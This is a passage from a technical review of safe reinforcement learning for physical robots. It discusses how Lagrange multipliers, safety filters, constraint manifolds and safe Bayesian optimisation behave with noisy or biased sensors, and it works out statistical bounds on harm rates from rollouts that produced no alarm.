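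Violations become rare as the robot gets safer, which is one difficulty with using a multiplier on hardware. If violations are independent, a count of n has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, so measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 25 violations. Collecting that many would take an hour and a half at SAC's rate of 49 per three-hour session, but five hours at SEVI's rate of 15, which is longer than the session.

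More frequent updates would make λ noisy. If the budget equals SEVI's rate and λ changes every ten minutes, the expected number of violations per interval is 0.83, and there is a 43% chance of none. λ would then fall even though the robot had become no safer. Costs that vary with force or kinetic energy would help if they also registered near misses, but they would need a different budget.

Combining a multiplier with a filter can also leave the policy unsafe, because the recorded cost omits the harmful steps that the filter prevents. Suppose the shelf-stacking arm's policy chooses 10 harmful steps per episode and the filter prevents 8 of them. The recorded cost is 2, which meets the budget, so λ does not rise and training does not push the policy to become any safer. If the operators later switch off the filter, the arm takes 10 harmful steps per episode. To avoid this, they would need to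 keep the filter running after training or include the blocked actions in the recorded cost during training.

### Constraints from measured state and safe Bayesian optimisation

Some methods, such as constraint-manifold methods, do without a harm detector by defining the constraint in terms of the robot's own position and speed. Suppose h(q) is the gripper's height above a shelf when the joints are at angles q, and the rule is h(q) ≥ 0. The method adds a non-negative variable z and requires h(q) − z = 0. The values of q and z that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The policy chooses only among movements along this surface, and a correction pulls the robot back if it drifts off.

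The method lets the robot learn the rule without a collision, but it relies on accurate measurements. If a calibration error makes the gripper appear 5 mm higher than it is, the robot can press 5 mm into the shelf while the recorded value of h(q) is 0. The method also requires that the harm can be expressed as a function of the robot's state. A height limit is easy to write that way, but whether a glass will crack also depends on the glass's properties.

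Safe Bayesian optimisation is designed to tune a few settings, such as a robot's approach speed and grip strength. It fits a statistical model to the measured safety of the settings tried so far and tests a new setting only if the model's cautious estimate is within the safety limit. According to Wendl and colleagues, the approach has worked on real systems but can tune only a few settings and typically ignores how one decision affects later ones.

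Its guarantees account for measurement noise, usually under the assumption that the noise averages to zero. Suppose the limit on contact force is 50 N and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 N. Averaging four tests of one setting gives a standard error of 0.5 N. If the operators require a margin of two standard errors, they accept the setting when the average is 49 N or less.

This margin doesn't cover a constant sensor error. If the sensor reads 5 N too low, the operators could accept a setting with a true force of 54 N, and more tests would shrink the margin without correcting the error.

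### What counted the violations

If the same sensor is used to train and evaluate a policy, any harm the sensor misses is absent from both the training data and the results. The best check is a second instrument that was not used in training. The table compares trials that used costs, force rewards or safety labels in different ways.

| Trial | Source of the safety signal in training | Measure of safety on hardware | Amount of hardware data |
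|---|---|---|---|
| Shithil and Liu | People's labels on recorded failures | Keep-out breaches and excessive force | Nine hours of training per method |
| *SafeDojo* | Contact predictions learned from simulated collisions | Contact with a box | 50 trials per method |
| Wendl and colleagues | Cost calculated from position and speed | The same cost | Five training runs per experiment |
| Mulkana and colleagues | Contact force in a simulator | Force at the wrist | 360 handovers |

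The race car is the clearest case of one signal being used both to guide the robot and to score its trials. In *SafeDojo*, the safety head didn't score the real trials, so its errors couldn't hide a collision. But the paper doesn't say whether a person or a sensor detected contact with the box, and a light touch could have gone unnoticed.

None of the four papers describes checking its measure of harm against a second instrument during the hardware trials. The tests of SEVI's critic compare its predictions with people's labels but don't check the labels. For the handovers, the researchers could have put a separate force sensor under a dummy hand and compared its readings with those from the wrist. For the box, pressure-sensitive film could have recorded touches that an observer missed.

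### What a record without alarms can prove

If a finished policy completes 50 rollouts (test episodes) without a detector alarm, its true alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that each rollout has the same independent probability p of an alarm, and comes from solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05.

The harm rate can be higher than the alarm rate because the detector misses some harmful rollouts. If it misses 40% of them, a harm rate of h produces an alarm rate of at least 0.6h, so a 5.8% limit on the alarm rate limits h to 5.8%/0.6, or 9.7%. False alarms don't raise this limit, because they only make a record without alarms less likely.

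| Rollouts without an alarm | Largest harm rate if the detector misses nothing | If it misses 40% of harmful rollouts | If it misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% | 29% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

To show that fewer than 1% of rollouts are harmful, operators need about 300 rollouts without an alarm if the detector is perfect, or about 500 if it misses 40% of harmful rollouts. They should estimate the miss rate by auditing the finished policy, since the rate can change during training.

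The rollouts also have to be independent. The 360 handovers came from 12 people who did 30 each, and the force the robot applied varied noticeably from person to person. None of the 12 experienced a force above the limit. If we count people instead of handovers, that result is compatible with up to 22% of people experiencing at least one such force in 30 handovers. This figure is pessimistic if the wrist sensor was accurate, because the highest measured force was a fifth of the limit.
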